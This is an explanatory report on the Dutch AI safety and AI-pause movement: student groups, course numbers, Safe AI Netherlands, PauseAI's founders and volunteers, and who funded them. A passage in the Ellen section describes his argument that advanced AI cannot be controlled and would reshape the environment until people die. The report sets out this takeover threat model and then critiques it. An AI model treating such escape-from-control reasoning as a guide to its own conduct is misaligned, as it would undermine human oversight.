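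The national total of 162 is also incomplete because there are no figures for Eindhoven, which was running the course and had hosted hackathons. The real total was therefore higher by an unknown amount.

The organisers also reported that the national WhatsApp community for AI safety had 115 members, which gives some indication of how many of these people stayed involved. Assuming nobody completed the course twice, at least 47 graduates were not in the national group, even if all 115 members had completed it. Presumably some were content with a local group, and others had learned what they wanted to know and gone back to their degrees.

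Going by these figures, more than 150 people in the Netherlands had spent a couple of months on the arguments for AI risk by late 2023. That is a useful pool for any employer or campaign that wants people who already understand the subject, but it is small next to the roughly 700 people who completed an introductory effective altruism course in 2022 and 2023. Nobody has published what the 162 did next, so it is impossible to say how many of them went into AI safety, or how many would have done so anyway.

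### The evening with OpenAI

The groups' largest event by far was a question-and-answer session on 27 September 2023 with three OpenAI researchers, Jeff Wu, Rosie Campbell and Daniel Kokotajlo, who appeared by video link. Donders was the lead organiser. HenningB and Herbert reported over 1,500 attendees in Amsterdam, Delft, Eindhoven and Groningen. Leiden University's *Live Q&A with OpenAI* (2023) also advertised an auditorium in The Hague as a venue.

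According to the programme, the evening began with a fifteen-minute introduction to AI safety, followed by half an hour from the researchers, who worked at the world's most famous AI company, and an hour of audience questions. It ended with a short talk called "What can we do?". The organisers used the opening and closing talks to promote AI safety. In their announcement, they openly warned that experts increasingly regarded the collapse of civilisation, and even extinction, as more than fringe possibilities.

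An audience of 1,500 is remarkable for an event run by student volunteers, and is more than nine times the number of course completions. But the turnout reflects curiosity, since ChatGPT was less than a year old and many students would have come to hear OpenAI staff talk about anything. Leiden University's flyer, *Live Q&A with OpenAI*, invited people to attend "on campus or online", and the organisers did not say whether the 1,500 included people who watched online.

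It is also unclear whether the evening brought in members. HenningB and Herbert published their figures eight weeks later, when most people who had joined a course because of the event would not yet have finished it. A second count in 2024 would have helped, but there does not seem to have been one.

The choice of guests shows that these groups had a different attitude to AI companies from PauseAI, which had begun with a protest outside a Microsoft office. The student organisers wanted to hear from people working on safety at a leading company, and some of their members hoped for such jobs. Donders later became less comfortable with OpenAI. In an EA Forum comment, he named Kokotajlo among at least seven safety-focused people who had left the company since its board dispute, and called their departure "a big deal".

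### Why the forum's working groups failed

HenningB and Herbert asked the forum's members what was holding them back. Most answers were about a lack of opportunities after the course, with too few practical projects, too few academics willing to supervise them, and too few AI safety jobs in the Netherlands and abroad. Groups did not always tell each other about the opportunities that existed. They also lacked a shared account of how their activities would reduce the risk. Some members wanted more activism, and some complained that the media treated catastrophic risk as taboo.

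The members voted for three goals: to try out three activities for course graduates, such as a mentorship programme, by mid-2024; to have a plan for approaching established academics by the end of March; and to jointly organise a national event for at least 200 people, which the organisers called an advocacy event in their summary. Small working groups were meant to carry out this work, but by the second meeting it was obvious that nobody had time for the groups.

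This is not very surprising, since the members had said that their groups were short of organisers, and the plan was to give those same organisers more to do. A student who already recruits participants, books rooms, leads a weekly discussion and has a thesis to write has little time for a committee. The forum had no staff or budget of its own to take over the work.

The forum also lacked independent researchers and AI policy groups, who were the most likely sources of projects, mentors and contacts with employers. The people it brought together all had the same problem. They could compare notes, which is useful when groups have barely been in touch, but they could not offer one another jobs.

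The target of 200 visitors looks strangely low for people who had just drawn 1,500. The division of labour probably explains the difference. Donders had taken charge of the OpenAI evening, and the local groups only had to provide a room and an audience. For a joint event, half a dozen organisations would first have had to agree on its purpose, and they had just told HenningB and Herbert that they did not share a set of assumptions.

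### The search for a director

The next plan, to pay somebody, came from the European Network for AI Safety (ENAIS). Researchers and organisers from several countries had launched the network in April 2023 to connect isolated groups.

ENAIS has some Dutch roots, but its launch announcement describes a decentralised effort by temporary volunteers across Europe. SAIN names Teun van der Weij, now a researcher at the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, as a co-founder. The nine people thanked in the announcement include Gergő Gáspár, who became the network's director. By November 2023 the network had raised money for part-time salaries, which put it ahead of most of the Dutch student groups.

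Some time after the forum, ENAIS invited people to express interest in becoming the founding director of "AIS Netherlands". The director would work 20 to 40 hours a week on courses, career advice, retreats and fellowships that placed professionals in Dutch policy organisations. The organisers hoped to pay €45,000 to €78,000 a year for a full-time post. They said they did not have the money, were still talking to funders, and might instead help the best candidate apply for a grant.

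Seven people signed the call, including Gáspár, Donders, James Herbert of EAN, a community manager from BlueDot Impact, the founder of a group on AI governance in Rotterdam, and Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory. Barten, a campaigner, was publicly backing a field-building organisation, though the director's job involved no campaigning. The director's success would depend on how many people got into research fellowships, started projects or moved into AI safety careers, which nobody had counted in 2023.

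No organisation seems to have started under the name AIS Netherlands. The plan may have become the Dutch Network for AI Safety (DNAIS), which launched in 2025 as part of BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Meet-up Amsterdam*. BlueDot Impact and EAN co-hosted the launch, and people from both had signed the call for a director. But shared backers are only weak evidence of a connection in such a small circle, and the invitation did not mention the call. Thirty-seven people registered for the evening, which offered networking and a talk on the geopolitics of AI. Evidence that DNAIS has done much on its own since is hard to find.

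### Safe AI Netherlands

SAIN, by contrast, didn't have to look for a director, because a student group's director already wanted the job. Alexander Müller was a master's student and co-director of the Groningen group when he wrote in his *About Me* that he was pushing for more local groups and a national organisation. In 2026 he founded SAIN with four others.

According to its *Over ons* ("About us") page, the foundation Safe AI Netherlands (SAIN) has chapters in Groningen, Amsterdam and Utrecht that share a course and other facilities. The Amsterdam group joined through the people who already ran it. Ana Paula Castillo, whom AI Safety Amsterdam lists as a co-director, is also a co-founder of SAIN, its head of growth and the director of its Amsterdam chapter. Müller lists DNAIS among the organisations SAIN works with, so the two are separate bodies.

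SAIN describes itself as a pipeline that narrows from a free course for anyone to full-time work in AI safety. It does most of its work in the early stages, where it recruits people, teaches them and supports a first research project. In the later stages it mainly makes introductions and writes recommendations. This division is sensible for a small organisation, but it means SAIN still depends on others for the jobs and senior mentors that the forum's members lacked in 2023.

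The group's project hub, which started in 2025, pairs beginners with experienced supervisors. Müller says there are four supervisors. Members have presented papers at NeurIPS and ICLR, two of the main machine learning conferences. Müller co-wrote one of them, on how often AI agents break EU law. The group has also worked with Westerkwartier, a municipality near Groningen, on rules for the municipality's use of AI.

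SAIN reports that more than 100 people in over nine cohorts have completed its courses, and that about 60 now do so each year. The total probably leaves out much of what the Amsterdam and Utrecht groups did before they became chapters. The three cities had already reported 95 completions by November 2023. If SAIN's total included all of those, only a few people would have finished a course in the three years since, which is hard to reconcile with 60 a year. So comparing SAIN's total with the forum's 162 doesn't show that interest has fallen.

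SAIN wants at least 250 people a year to be completing the course by mid-2027, about four times the present number. It plans to teach the same standard course in more cities, and is advertising for paid teams to start chapters in Eindhoven, Delft and The Hague. EAN's 2022 expansion suggests this is possible, though EAN did not keep up the pace for long.

SAIN calls these three cities new, yet Eindhoven and Delft both had AI safety groups in 2023, and Delft's was the busiest in the country. It seems more likely that those groups have shrunk or stopped than that they still exist outside SAIN, since an organisation would have little reason to pay for a new team where a strong one was already working. Student groups lose their most experienced people every year or two. Wehner was in the second year of his master's when he spoke to Delta, and Patrik Bartak, who helped coordinate the Delft group,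 is now an adviser in Amsterdam. A national foundation with some paid staff could at least keep the course materials and contacts when students leave.

SAIN also says that it is a good outcome when somebody takes one course and returns to law, medicine or public administration, because they take what they have learned with them. That may well be true, but it makes the pipeline difficult to evaluate. If entering and leaving the field both count as success, SAIN can be judged only by how many people take the course, which doesn't show whether those people changed anything.

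The careers of a few organisers are easier to follow. Van der Weij went into research and now advises SAIN. Donders, another SAIN adviser, works for the national government as a strategic adviser on AI. Foresight Institute's *Jelle Donders* says he is also working towards a Dutch AI Security Institute, a state body that would be separate from SAIN and DNAIS. The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten wants EU AI talks at UN* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Rob Jetten backed a Dutch AI safety institute that September. His position is hard to credit to a former student organiser, given how much else had happened in AI that year. But a state institute would need staff, and might offer some of the jobs that the groups have lacked since 2023.

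## Did the networks supply founders and volunteers?

There is no good evidence that Otto Barten or Joep Meindertsma belonged to a Dutch effective altruist or rationalist group before he started his campaign. Both had taken ideas about AI from thinkers those groups admired, and both turned to effective altruists for help after starting their campaigns. Remmelt Ellen, who co-founded EAN, did go from Dutch effective altruism to trying to stop AI development, but he left effective altruism along the way and runs neither campaign. The volunteers are harder to trace because PauseAI mostly found them online and nobody has published a count of where they came from.

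The evidence linking these people to the networks varies a lot in strength. A link is documented if a record or the person's own account establishes it, probable if the evidence points to it but a step is missing, and unproven if it only fits the known facts.

### Barten and the founding of ERO

Barten came to the Existential Risk Observatory (ERO) from engineering and business. When ERO introduced itself on the EA Forum in August 2021, it said he had trained as a physicist and sustainable energy engineer, worked as a consultant, and founded and sold a start-up that made smart charging systems for electric cars. In *Losgeslagen superintelligentie* ("Superintelligence on the loose"), a 2023 article for the weekly De Groene Amsterdammer, Van Heezik instead called him a student who had announced a Dutch existential-risk club on an effective altruist platform.

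ERO's version is probably right, even though Barten had an interest in looking experienced. Its claim that he had founded and sold a company is specific, and Dutch readers could check it. Van Heezik was also careless about other people's biographies. He called the Estonian Jaan Tallinn a Finn, and his wording implies that Tallinn co-founded ERO as well as funding it, although ERO named Barten as its founder and was funding itself in 2021. Barten might have gone back to university at some point, but "student" would still be a poor description of him.

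The difference matters because van Heezik was describing a movement that uses billionaires' money to draw students into work on extinction risk. That description closely fits a student who announces a club on the movement's own platform, but it fits less well for a man who had already built and sold a company and didn't need a movement to show him how to start an organisation.

It is less clear how Barten became interested in existential risk, since he did not explain this in the announcement. According to van Heezik, Barten and Meindertsma both said that lectures by Nick Bostrom had influenced them. Bostrom, the Swedish philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), led the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, which shaped how both effective altruists and rationalists think about AI. The influence on the two men is documented only in a journalist's one-sentence paraphrase, which covers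 them together and does not include the date or place of any lecture. Many of Bostrom's talks are online, so either man could have watched one without meeting a Dutch effective altruist.

By August 2021 Barten knew how people in the field argued. He said that communication with the general public was neglected, which is a standard effective altruist reason for taking up a problem. He also discussed information hazards, the danger that spreading true information will help somebody do harm, and answered the worry that clumsy publicity might cause panic or turn the subject into a party-political fight. He would be unlikely to anticipate these objections after only a lecture or two, so he must have read a good deal or talked to people who had. But there is no proof that he belonged to any group before 2021.

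When Barten made the announcement, three months after founding ERO, it already had a board and staff, and few of them had any obvious connection with the movement:

| Person | Role at ERO in 2021 | Background ERO gave |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Otto Barten | founder and president | physics, energy engineering, business |
| Joep Sauren | treasurer | entrepreneur |
| Marko van der Wal | secretary | communication, at a leading Dutch publisher |
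| Francesca Fleurbaay | conference organiser | psychology |
| Craig Laurie Quarg | researcher | social work and social theory |
| Pierre Vandenberghe | content marketer | marketing and operations |
| Ben Bucknall | researcher | pure mathematics |

Vandenberghe is the only one whose biography mentions rationality or effective altruism. The biographies are two or three lines long, so some of the others may have had ties that ERO left out. Still, ERO was asking effective altruists for cooperation, so it had good reason to mention such ties.

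ERO gave "personal network reasons" for starting in the Netherlands. It did not specify the network, but van der Wal's job suggests that it included people in publishing, who would be more useful than a reading group for placing articles in newspapers. ERO also advertised on the EA Forum for a full-time intern and a freelance press officer. It hoped the press officer would already know the right people in Dutch public debate, but most effective altruists would not have had those contacts.

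### What Meindertsma did before PauseAI

Meindertsma, a software developer, had spent years working on tools for democracy. He co-founded Argu, an open-source platform where people could suggest ideas to their government, discuss them and vote. According to his GitHub profile, he and his colleagues also built a search engine for the documents of government meetings, which more than 220 Dutch municipalities and provinces have joined. He also runs Ontola, a software firm that tries to give people more control over their data.

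This work seems a more natural preparation for PauseAI than an effective altruist course would have been. Argu was meant to involve ordinary people in political decisions, and PauseAI asks them to write to their representatives. But when Meindertsma told his story to Spencer Greenberg on the podcast Clearer Thinking, in *Should we pause AI development until we're sure we can do it* (2024), he emphasised that he had thought about AI safety for about seven years as an abstract and very interesting topic. He had assumed that any disaster would come after his lifetime and that it was "somebody else's problem to fix".

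OpenAI's language models GPT-3 and GPT-4 changed his mind. Around the launch of GPT-4 in March 2023, he began to feel that he and his family might die from AI, and for about two months he cried every few days. He compared the experience to grief after the diagnosis of a dangerous disease. He was also frustrated that people who accepted the risk in theory did nothing about it. PauseAI held its first protest in May 2023.

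If PauseAI's founder had been thinking about AI risk for seven years by 2023, he began around 2016. The LessWrong and effective altruist meetings in Utrecht, where he later founded the group, took place in 2013 and 2014, so they probably didn't prompt his interest. EAN's new student groups date from 2022, long after he had started reading about the subject.

There is no proof that Meindertsma belonged to an effective altruist or rationalist group before May 2023, and on balance it seems unlikely. Greenberg did not ask him about it and he did not bring it up, though that alone would not mean much. But his account of those seven years doesn't sound like that of a committed effective altruist, who would have felt some pressure to work on a problem that might kill everyone, or at least to donate. Meindertsma had his own life and left the problem to others. The coordination forum's term for PauseAI,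 "EA-adjacent", also normally means near the movement but not in it.

The influence of rationalist ideas on Meindertsma is much better documented. In a July 2025 interview with Corporate Crime Reporter, *Joep Meindertsma on the Existential Threat Posed by Artificial Intelligence*, he credited Eliezer Yudkowsky with the analogy that an AI might wipe us out much as people build a road over an anthill, without having anything against the ants. The interview took place two years after PauseAI began, so it does not show when he first read Yudkowsky. But he had very probably come across Yudkowsky before 2023, because he had spent seven years reading about AI safety and Yudkowsky was one of the subject's best-known writers.

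### Why Ellen left effective altruism

Ellen is the only person known to have gone from leading Dutch effective altruism to working against AI development. He started organising for the movement in 2015, but writes on the funding site Manifund that he no longer considers himself part of the EA community. He helped launch the first AI Safety Camp, a programme in which teams take on AI safety projects under a research lead. He still coordinates it with Robert Kralisch and oversees the projects on stopping or pausing AI.

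Ellen is the camp's documented Dutch connection, but the camp is not especially Dutch. Its third edition took place in a Spanish hotel, and the fourth moved online because of the pandemic. It is also not mainly a campaign. In both 2024 and 2025, it hosted about five projects on stopping or pausing AI and roughly five times as many others, most of them research on making AI safe.

He stopped believing in that kind of research because he thinks nobody could control a sufficiently advanced AI. He argues that a more capable system needs more components, and that the ways these can affect one another and their surroundings multiply faster than any controller can predict and correct. Some uncontrolled effects would help the machinery maintain and copy itself, so those effects would persist and accumulate. Machines also need different conditions from people. Over time the machinery would change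 the environment to suit itself, and people would die, whatever goals its designers had given it.

Ellen also thought that the AI safety community was helping the companies it worried about. He pointed out that Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million and that 80,000 Hours had advised talented engineers to work there. Some alignment researchers had developed techniques that made OpenAI's products easier to sell. He told possible donors that former participants in his own camp had gone to OpenAI and DeepMind, and that this was a reason not to fund the camp.

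By 2023 he had discussed his concerns with effective altruists, rationalists and longtermists in more than a hundred conversations, and had watched them carry on as before. He did not expect people who had built careers in alignment to change direction. He wanted to work with artists, writers, data workers and others whom AI was already harming, and he tried to raise money for lawsuits over pirated data, misused models and pollution from computing. He thought people who feared extinction relied too much on their own "intellectual nerdy circles" for ideas about slowing AI down.

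Some people who objected to this were not against slowing AI down. One possible funder of the lawsuits seems to have found Ellen's public criticism of AI safety researchers insulting, and questioned whether he was any better at avoiding conflict than the people he criticised. This funder would "much rather" have paid him to lead a protest march. Meindertsma was doing roughly that the same year. A donor to the camp worried that calls to stop or pause AI were polarising, and leaned towards thinking that getting advanced AI sooner might be good. Ellen replied that a slowdown would give alignment researchers more time, and would not have to divide them unless they were boosting the companies' work.

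Several AI safety researchers rejected his argument about control. Some thought a superintelligent system would be able to notice and cancel any dangerous side effects of its own operation. Others could not follow the argument even after long discussions. A few people advised against supporting or joining the camp because of him. A fellow organiser defended him, saying he had not accepted any project she would have turned down.

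The weak point in Ellen's argument is the step from uncontrolled effects to deadly ones. Any complicated system, such as a city or a human body, has effects that nobody controls, and most are harmless. Ellen has to show something much stronger than that perfect control is impossible, namely that the effects that help the machinery survive would build up until they killed people, and that no controller could stop them in time.

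None of this shows that Ellen linked EAN to the two campaigns. PauseAI does not list him among its staff, chapter leaders or board members, and his plan for lawsuits was quite different from Meindertsma's protests. The two may well have been in touch, since both were Dutch and opposed AI development in the same year, but there is no proof that Ellen helped found PauseAI. He gained years of practice as an organiser in effective altruism, then gave up on persuading its members.

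### How PauseAI found its volunteers

PauseAI started as a server on the chat platform Discord. PauseAI (2023) asked people to sign up there for its first protest, in Brussels on 23 May 2023. Volpicelli's Politico article *The rag-tag group trying to pause AI in Brussels* (2023) reported that five members came, while Meindertsma remembers seven. Will Petillo, who joined about six months after PauseAI began, recalled in *Getting Into PauseAI w/ Will Petillo*, an episode of the podcast Into AI Safety, that it was still just a Discord server with Meindertsma "doing some stuff".

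Matilda da Rui and Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, gave a similar account in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* (2026). They wrote that the organisation recruited its first members online and held weekly group calls. Individual volunteers, most of whom were new to organising and advocacy, then started groups in their own countries. They may have read about AI risk for years, but few had much practice in running an organisation, which is the main thing they could have learned on a student group's board.

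The server had about 800 members when Meindertsma spoke to Greenberg. They probably spoke around the end of 2023, because Meindertsma placed that March's open letter about nine months earlier. Even if all 115 members of the Dutch student groups' national WhatsApp community had joined, they would have made up only about a seventh of the server. But the server was international, so its size is little evidence of who the Dutch members were.

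Online recruitment does not rule out the networks as a source of volunteers either, because people have to see a link to the server somewhere. PauseAI posted such links on forums used by effective altruists and rationalists. *The International PauseAI Protest* (Miller, Elmore and joepio, 2023), posted on the EA Forum on 12 October 2023, set out arguments about a pause and promoted a protest in seven countries. "Joepio" is Meindertsma's username on GitHub, and almost certainly his here too. The day before the protest, the organisers posted notices on the EA Forum (*Tomorrow the largest AI Safety protest ever*) and LessWrong (*TOMORROW*). Both included a gathering in The Hague. The organisers appealed to effective altruists in their own terms, calling attendance a "rare impact opportunity" that money could not replace.

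Meindertsma's two co-authors now lead PauseAI's British and American organisations. Holly Elmore, who leads the American one, has an orange diamond beside her name on the forum, which people use to show that they have pledged to give away at least a tenth of their income. This is a documented tie to effective altruism, and none of this kind is documented for either Dutch founder.

Research on other movements gives some reason to expect that the networks mattered. Da Rui and Fournes cite the sociologist Doug McAdam, who studied volunteers for Freedom Summer, the dangerous 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi. All the applicants believed in the cause, but those who went were more likely to know other participants and to have organised before. By analogy, a Dutch student who already feared AI would be more likely to join a protest if friends from a reading group were going.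 But protesting in The Hague is much less risky than Freedom Summer was, so people may have needed less encouragement from friends.

The early protesters' professions are consistent with recruitment from the networks but don't prove it. Meindertsma told Greenberg that many were AI engineers, software engineers or others with technical backgrounds, and that PauseAI was trying to attract a wider range of people. Effective altruist and rationalist groups attract many such people, but so does any server about AI. PauseAI's website was also a programmers' project. Its code is public, and GitHub users have copied it 70 times, which is usually the first step for an outsider who wants to propose a change.

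There appears to be no count of where Dutch PauseAI volunteers came from. Until a campaign in early 2026, PauseAI could not track how many people took part in its campaigns. About 200 people a month now apply to volunteer worldwide, so adding a question to the application form about where applicants came from would fill most of this gap within a year. The Netherlands is also easy to overlook in PauseAI's own reporting, because its *About Us* page names chapter leaders in twelve countries but none in the Netherlands. However, all three members of the global board, Meindertsma, Barten and Michiel van den Ingh, are Dutch or based there.

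Evidence from other countries is mixed. In Germany, according to da Rui and Fournes, leaders of new local groups either come from the existing volunteers or are found through outreach to effective altruist and AI safety communities. PauseAI therefore recruits from these networks where it has an organised chapter, and someone has probably done the same in the Netherlands. One of the founding directors of PauseAI Australia, a maths teacher with no political connections, learned about AI risk mainly by reading posts on the forum where da Rui and Fournes published their account. A founder can thus come from the networks' readership without ever having attended a meeting.

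The same teacher estimated that about half the people who join PauseAI care much less about extinction than about other AI-related harms or grievances. These people are unlikely to have come through effective altruism or LessWrong, where extinction has always been the main reason to worry about AI. The estimate is one volunteer's impression from the other side of the world, but a campaign that gets newspaper coverage will attract people who have never heard of either movement. If Dutch volunteers are at all similar, recruits from outside the networks are common.

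### Campaigners at effective altruist events

Dutch campaigners and effective altruists have had documented contact through the coordination forum and the call for a national AI safety director, but the organisers involved already had organisations to represent.

A 2026 event in Amsterdam is better evidence about volunteers, because anyone could come. Effective Altruism Amsterdam invited Marnix van der Schoot of PauseAI to its event *Should we pause AI?* to argue for a pause and describe a realistic strategy for getting one. The announcement warned of an AI that was finding security flaws experts had missed for decades. Questions, a discussion and drinks followed van der Schoot's fifty-minute talk at the University of Amsterdam. Eighteen people attended, a good turnout for a local effective altruist event.

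An effective altruist group was giving PauseAI a chance to recruit three years after the campaign began. Somebody at one of these evenings has quite likely gone on to volunteer, but nobody has reported how many did. The hosts were recruiting too, telling visitors that they needed no prior knowledge of effective altruism and could use the evening to get to know the group. Someone who came because of PauseAI might just as easily have ended up in an effective altruist reading group.

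## Who paid, and what did the money support?

The two Dutch campaigns, the Existential Risk Observatory (ERO) and PauseAI, began on their founders' own money and unpaid time. ERO announced its first grant in 2022, the year after it started. In September 2025, more than two years after its first protest, PauseAI announced money from the Future of Life Institute, which later became its largest funder. Technology billionaires paid for some organising in the Netherlands, but the best documented case is a student who spent a year setting up university groups.

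Most of the known figures come from the funders or the recipients themselves. In order, they cover community-building, field-building and advocacy:

| Recipient | Funder | Year | Amount | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EA Netherlands (EAN) | unclear | latest grant period | about €197,000 | salaries and programmes, without the conference |
| New student EA groups | EAN | 2022 | €750 each | starting up |
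| EA Eindhoven | Centre for Effective Altruism, Open Philanthropy | not given | not given | not given |
| Jelle Donders | Open Philanthropy | probably around 2022 | not given | a year of community-building |
| AIS Netherlands | none found | after 2023 | none (planned salary €45,000–78,000) | a national director |
| Legal Safety Lab | Jaan Tallinn, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2025 | $101,000 | general support |
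| Timaeus | the same | 2025 | $276,000 | general support |
| Catalyze Impact | the same | 2025 | $74,000 | general support |
| AI Safety Camp | the same | 2025 | $200,000 | general support |
| ERO | its founders | 2021–2022 | not given | starting up |
| ERO | Survival and Flourishing Fund | from 2022 | "modest" | not given |
| ERO | Long-Term Future Fund, International Center for Future Generations | by late 2024 | "modest" | not given |
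| PauseAI | 16 gifts on the site Manifund | 2024–2025 | $93,574 | volunteer stipends, then staff |
| PauseAI | Future of Life Institute | 2025 | not given | expansion, including four paid posts |
| PauseAI | all donors together | 2023–2026 | under $600,000 | everything |
| PauseAI US (separate) | Future of Life Institute | 2026 | $200,000 | public awareness |

The four 2025 figures from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) are recommendations. The *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $206,000 of the sum for Timaeus and $110,000 of the sum for AI Safety Camp as conditional on other donors giving as well.

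### Groups and courses

EAN has the largest known budget of any Dutch effective altruist group, but it isn't clear who contributed how much. The Centre for Effective Altruism turned EAN's founders down in 2017, but by 2022 it was paying for at least part of the same work by supporting the new student organisers.

EAN gave ten student groups a total of €7,500 in starting money. Its main expense was the time of the staff who found and advised the students.

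Donders is the clearest example of what a grant could do. His Donders profile records a "community building gap year on Open Phil grant" between his bachelor's degree in Eindhoven and his master's. He doesn't give the amount or the year, but his Eindhoven group dates from 2022. He might have started one group without the grant, but he probably would not have started all four while studying full-time.

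Open Philanthropy, which spends the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, helped fund the Dutch student groups. These groups taught courses and did not campaign.

Such money was not easy to get. For the planned national AI safety body, ENAIS had to advertise for a director without a salary to offer. The advertisement listed Timaeus, Catalyze and the Legal Safety Lab among the organisations the director would work with. Recommended grants to those three in Tallinn's 2025 round totalled $451,000, several times the top of the advertised salary range. It is unclear how much of this money was for work in the Netherlands. The Legal Safety Lab is a Dutch foundation, but the grants for Timaeus and Catalyze went to bodies incorporated elsewhere.

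### ERO's modest grants

In 2021, before anyone had given it a grant, ERO set up a legal entity, hired a freelance publicist, held a conference and paid for social media posts that reached about 300,000 people. In early 2022 it still depended heavily on its founders for both work and money, which it considered a serious risk.

The SFF grant came later that year. By November 2023, van Heezik reported, ERO was Otto Barten's full-time job. This was probably the grants' most important effect, since a founder who has to earn a living elsewhere has less time to write opinion articles. A year later, ERO was short of money again. Barten wrote in an appeal to donors that it had enough for about five months. The appeal is undated, but he posted it on the day TIME published his treaty proposal, in November 2024.

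Barten also estimated that $35,000 would pay for roughly two articles in leading media and ten in lesser ones. ERO had published twice as many in the previous two years, with four articles in TIME and about twenty other items, so he was in effect pricing its media work at $35,000 a year. An event with well-known speakers would cost about $20,000 and a policy paper about $18,000. A year of media work, one event and one paper would therefore cost about $73,000, roughly a third of EAN's budget. These are a fundraiser's estimates, and Barten admitted that he could not cleanly separate media work from the rest. But he had little reason to understate the costs by much, because a donor who believed him would expect the articles.

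### The one large gift to PauseAI

PauseAI became a registered foundation in February 2024 but still could not afford to hire anyone full-time, according to an early version of its donation page. Its board members, including Joep Meindertsma and Barten, are unpaid but may claim expenses. A full estimate of the campaign's cost would have to include the value of Meindertsma's time, which may well have been worth more than all the early donations.

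In late 2024 PauseAI asked for money on Manifund, a site where donors can read and discuss funding requests. Its proposal, *Help the largest AI activist group grow*, set a goal of €42,000, enough to give twenty local organisers €2,100 each for a year. This is the most that Dutch tax law lets a charity give a volunteer tax-free. In return, organisers would work about eight hours a week and hold at least six events, three of them protests, letter-writing sessions or something similarly direct. The payment works out to about €5 an hour.

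According to the appeal, Sophie Wucherer, the community manager who would help run the scheme, had run and expanded an effective altruist group in Maastricht.

PauseAI raised more than double its target, mostly from one donor. Meindertsma's Manifund account records sixteen gifts totalling $93,574. Greg Colbourn gave $85,500 of this in a single gift, and the other fifteen gifts came to $8,074, less than a fifth of the goal. Colbourn had given PauseAI's separate American organisation the same amount before fees. He thought a global moratorium was almost the only way to survive the next five to ten years, and wrote that there was "no point being rich when the world ends". He urged others with a net worth of seven figures or more to donate too, which suggests he was a millionaire rather than a billionaire. He was also disappointed that the big AI safety funders still put nearly all their money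 into technical work.

The smaller donors gave with reservations. Michael Dickens thought public advocacy was probably the best use of an extra dollar because technical research was less neglected. This is a typical effective altruist way to choose a cause. He added that it was too early to say whether PauseAI was doing a good job. Michaël Trazzi found €2,100 cheap for a year of somebody's work, but noted that PauseAI had organised few protests in 2024 and thought none had brought 100 people to one place. People who reason like this have usually read a lot of effective altruist or rationalist writing, so readers of that writing probably supplied some of the early money, even though the networks' institutions did not.

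Ellen, who had co-founded EAN but since left the effective altruism movement, gave $50. He wrote that he trusted Meindertsma and a few other organisers he knew at PauseAI. The comment confirms that he and Meindertsma were in contact by late 2024.

At the time of the appeal, about 80% of PauseAI's income came from individuals. PauseAI's undated *Roadmap and Funding Scenarios* reports about €90,000 in the bank and over €40,000 already given to volunteers' projects. Its membership figures match those in the appeal, so the two documents were probably written within a few months of each other, and much of the €90,000 may have come from Colbourn's gift.

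Support from the Future of Life Institute allowed PauseAI to expand. *A new phase for PauseAI* announced the support without giving the amount, and advertised four paid positions. Even so, by mid-2026 PauseAI had run on less than $600,000 in total, and had enough money left to last until October. It estimated that it needed at least $300,000 a year to survive, and wanted to hire a fundraiser so that losing one grant could no longer force it to close.

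Proper accounts would answer most of the remaining questions. According to PauseAI's legal page, the foundation's first financial year ran from February 2024 to the end of 2025, with a report due within six months. That deadline passed in June 2026, and no published report is easy to find.

### How much was for the Netherlands?

Very little of PauseAI's money has a documented Dutch purpose. The foundation is Dutch, and some donations paid for the notary who set it up, but it finances an international organisation. Two of the four jobs advertised in 2025 were to lead the British and French chapters. PauseAI offers the volunteer stipends in every country except the United States, where the American organisation is responsible for volunteers. When PauseAI tried to raise another €21,000 for ten stipends in 2026, it advertised protests in Paris and chapters on four continents. Dutch volunteers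 could also apply for stipends and project grants, and some may have received them.

Money received by PauseAI's British and American organisations can easily be mistaken for funding of the Dutch foundation. An older version of PauseAI's legal page lists PauseAI UK and PauseAI US as separate legal entities, both set up a few weeks before the Dutch one. The $200,000 in the Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026) went to the American organisation. PauseAI UK raises its own funds and at one point had only enough money left for about three months.

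ERO's spending was moving abroad too. In 2021 it paid for publicity for articles in Dutch newspapers, but in 2024 Barten pitched donors work for TIME, international summits and a global treaty. Grants that arrived after 2022 can explain only part of ERO's presence in the Dutch press, because it placed its first articles there before receiving them.

### Do billionaires stand behind the movement?

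Van Heezik made the best-known Dutch case that technology billionaires influence AI policy through the groups they fund, in De Groene Amsterdammer in November 2023. Most of his article was about Britain and the United States. He described billionaires funding foundations, which fund think tanks, which supply governments with experts who warn of extinction. This chain makes the industry's influence on policy hard to trace. Critics he interviewed thought the companies benefited because talk of extinction drew attention away from the harm their products were already doing. According to van Heezik, Open Philanthropy had set aside almost half a billion for recruiting talent, and students could get fellowships of $80,000 a year.

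He had less evidence for the Netherlands. He named Tallinn as ERO's sponsor but gave no sum, and he named no funder of PauseAI. The dates count against a claim that billionaires created these campaigns, since Barten and his colleagues had paid for ERO themselves and PauseAI was still a group of volunteers when the article appeared.

The amounts are also evidence against his claim. A Dutch PauseAI organiser could hope for €2,100 a year, less than a thirtieth of the American fellowship. Recommended grants in Tallinn's 2025 round totalled $34.33 million, and the published list, which covers most of them, includes neither ERO nor PauseAI. Open Philanthropy's grants database shows $4,132,488 in 2025 for the research group Epoch AI, about seven times as much as PauseAI had received from all sources in three years.

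In *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, Gates (2026) called grassroots advocacy arguably the most underfunded area in AI safety. Gates used to run a grassroots organisation and was asking for donations, so the opinion is hardly neutral, but the known Dutch figures are consistent with it.

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made a similar argument to van Heezik's but went further. Fortune (2025) reported that he considered public distrust of AI to be manufactured. He relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who traced much of the money behind hundreds of organisations to a few effective altruist donors, including Moskovitz and Tallinn, and put the total at over $1 billion. PauseAI's three-year income would be less than a tenth of one per cent of that, far less than donors could have given if they had wanted to manufacture a protest movement in the Netherlands.

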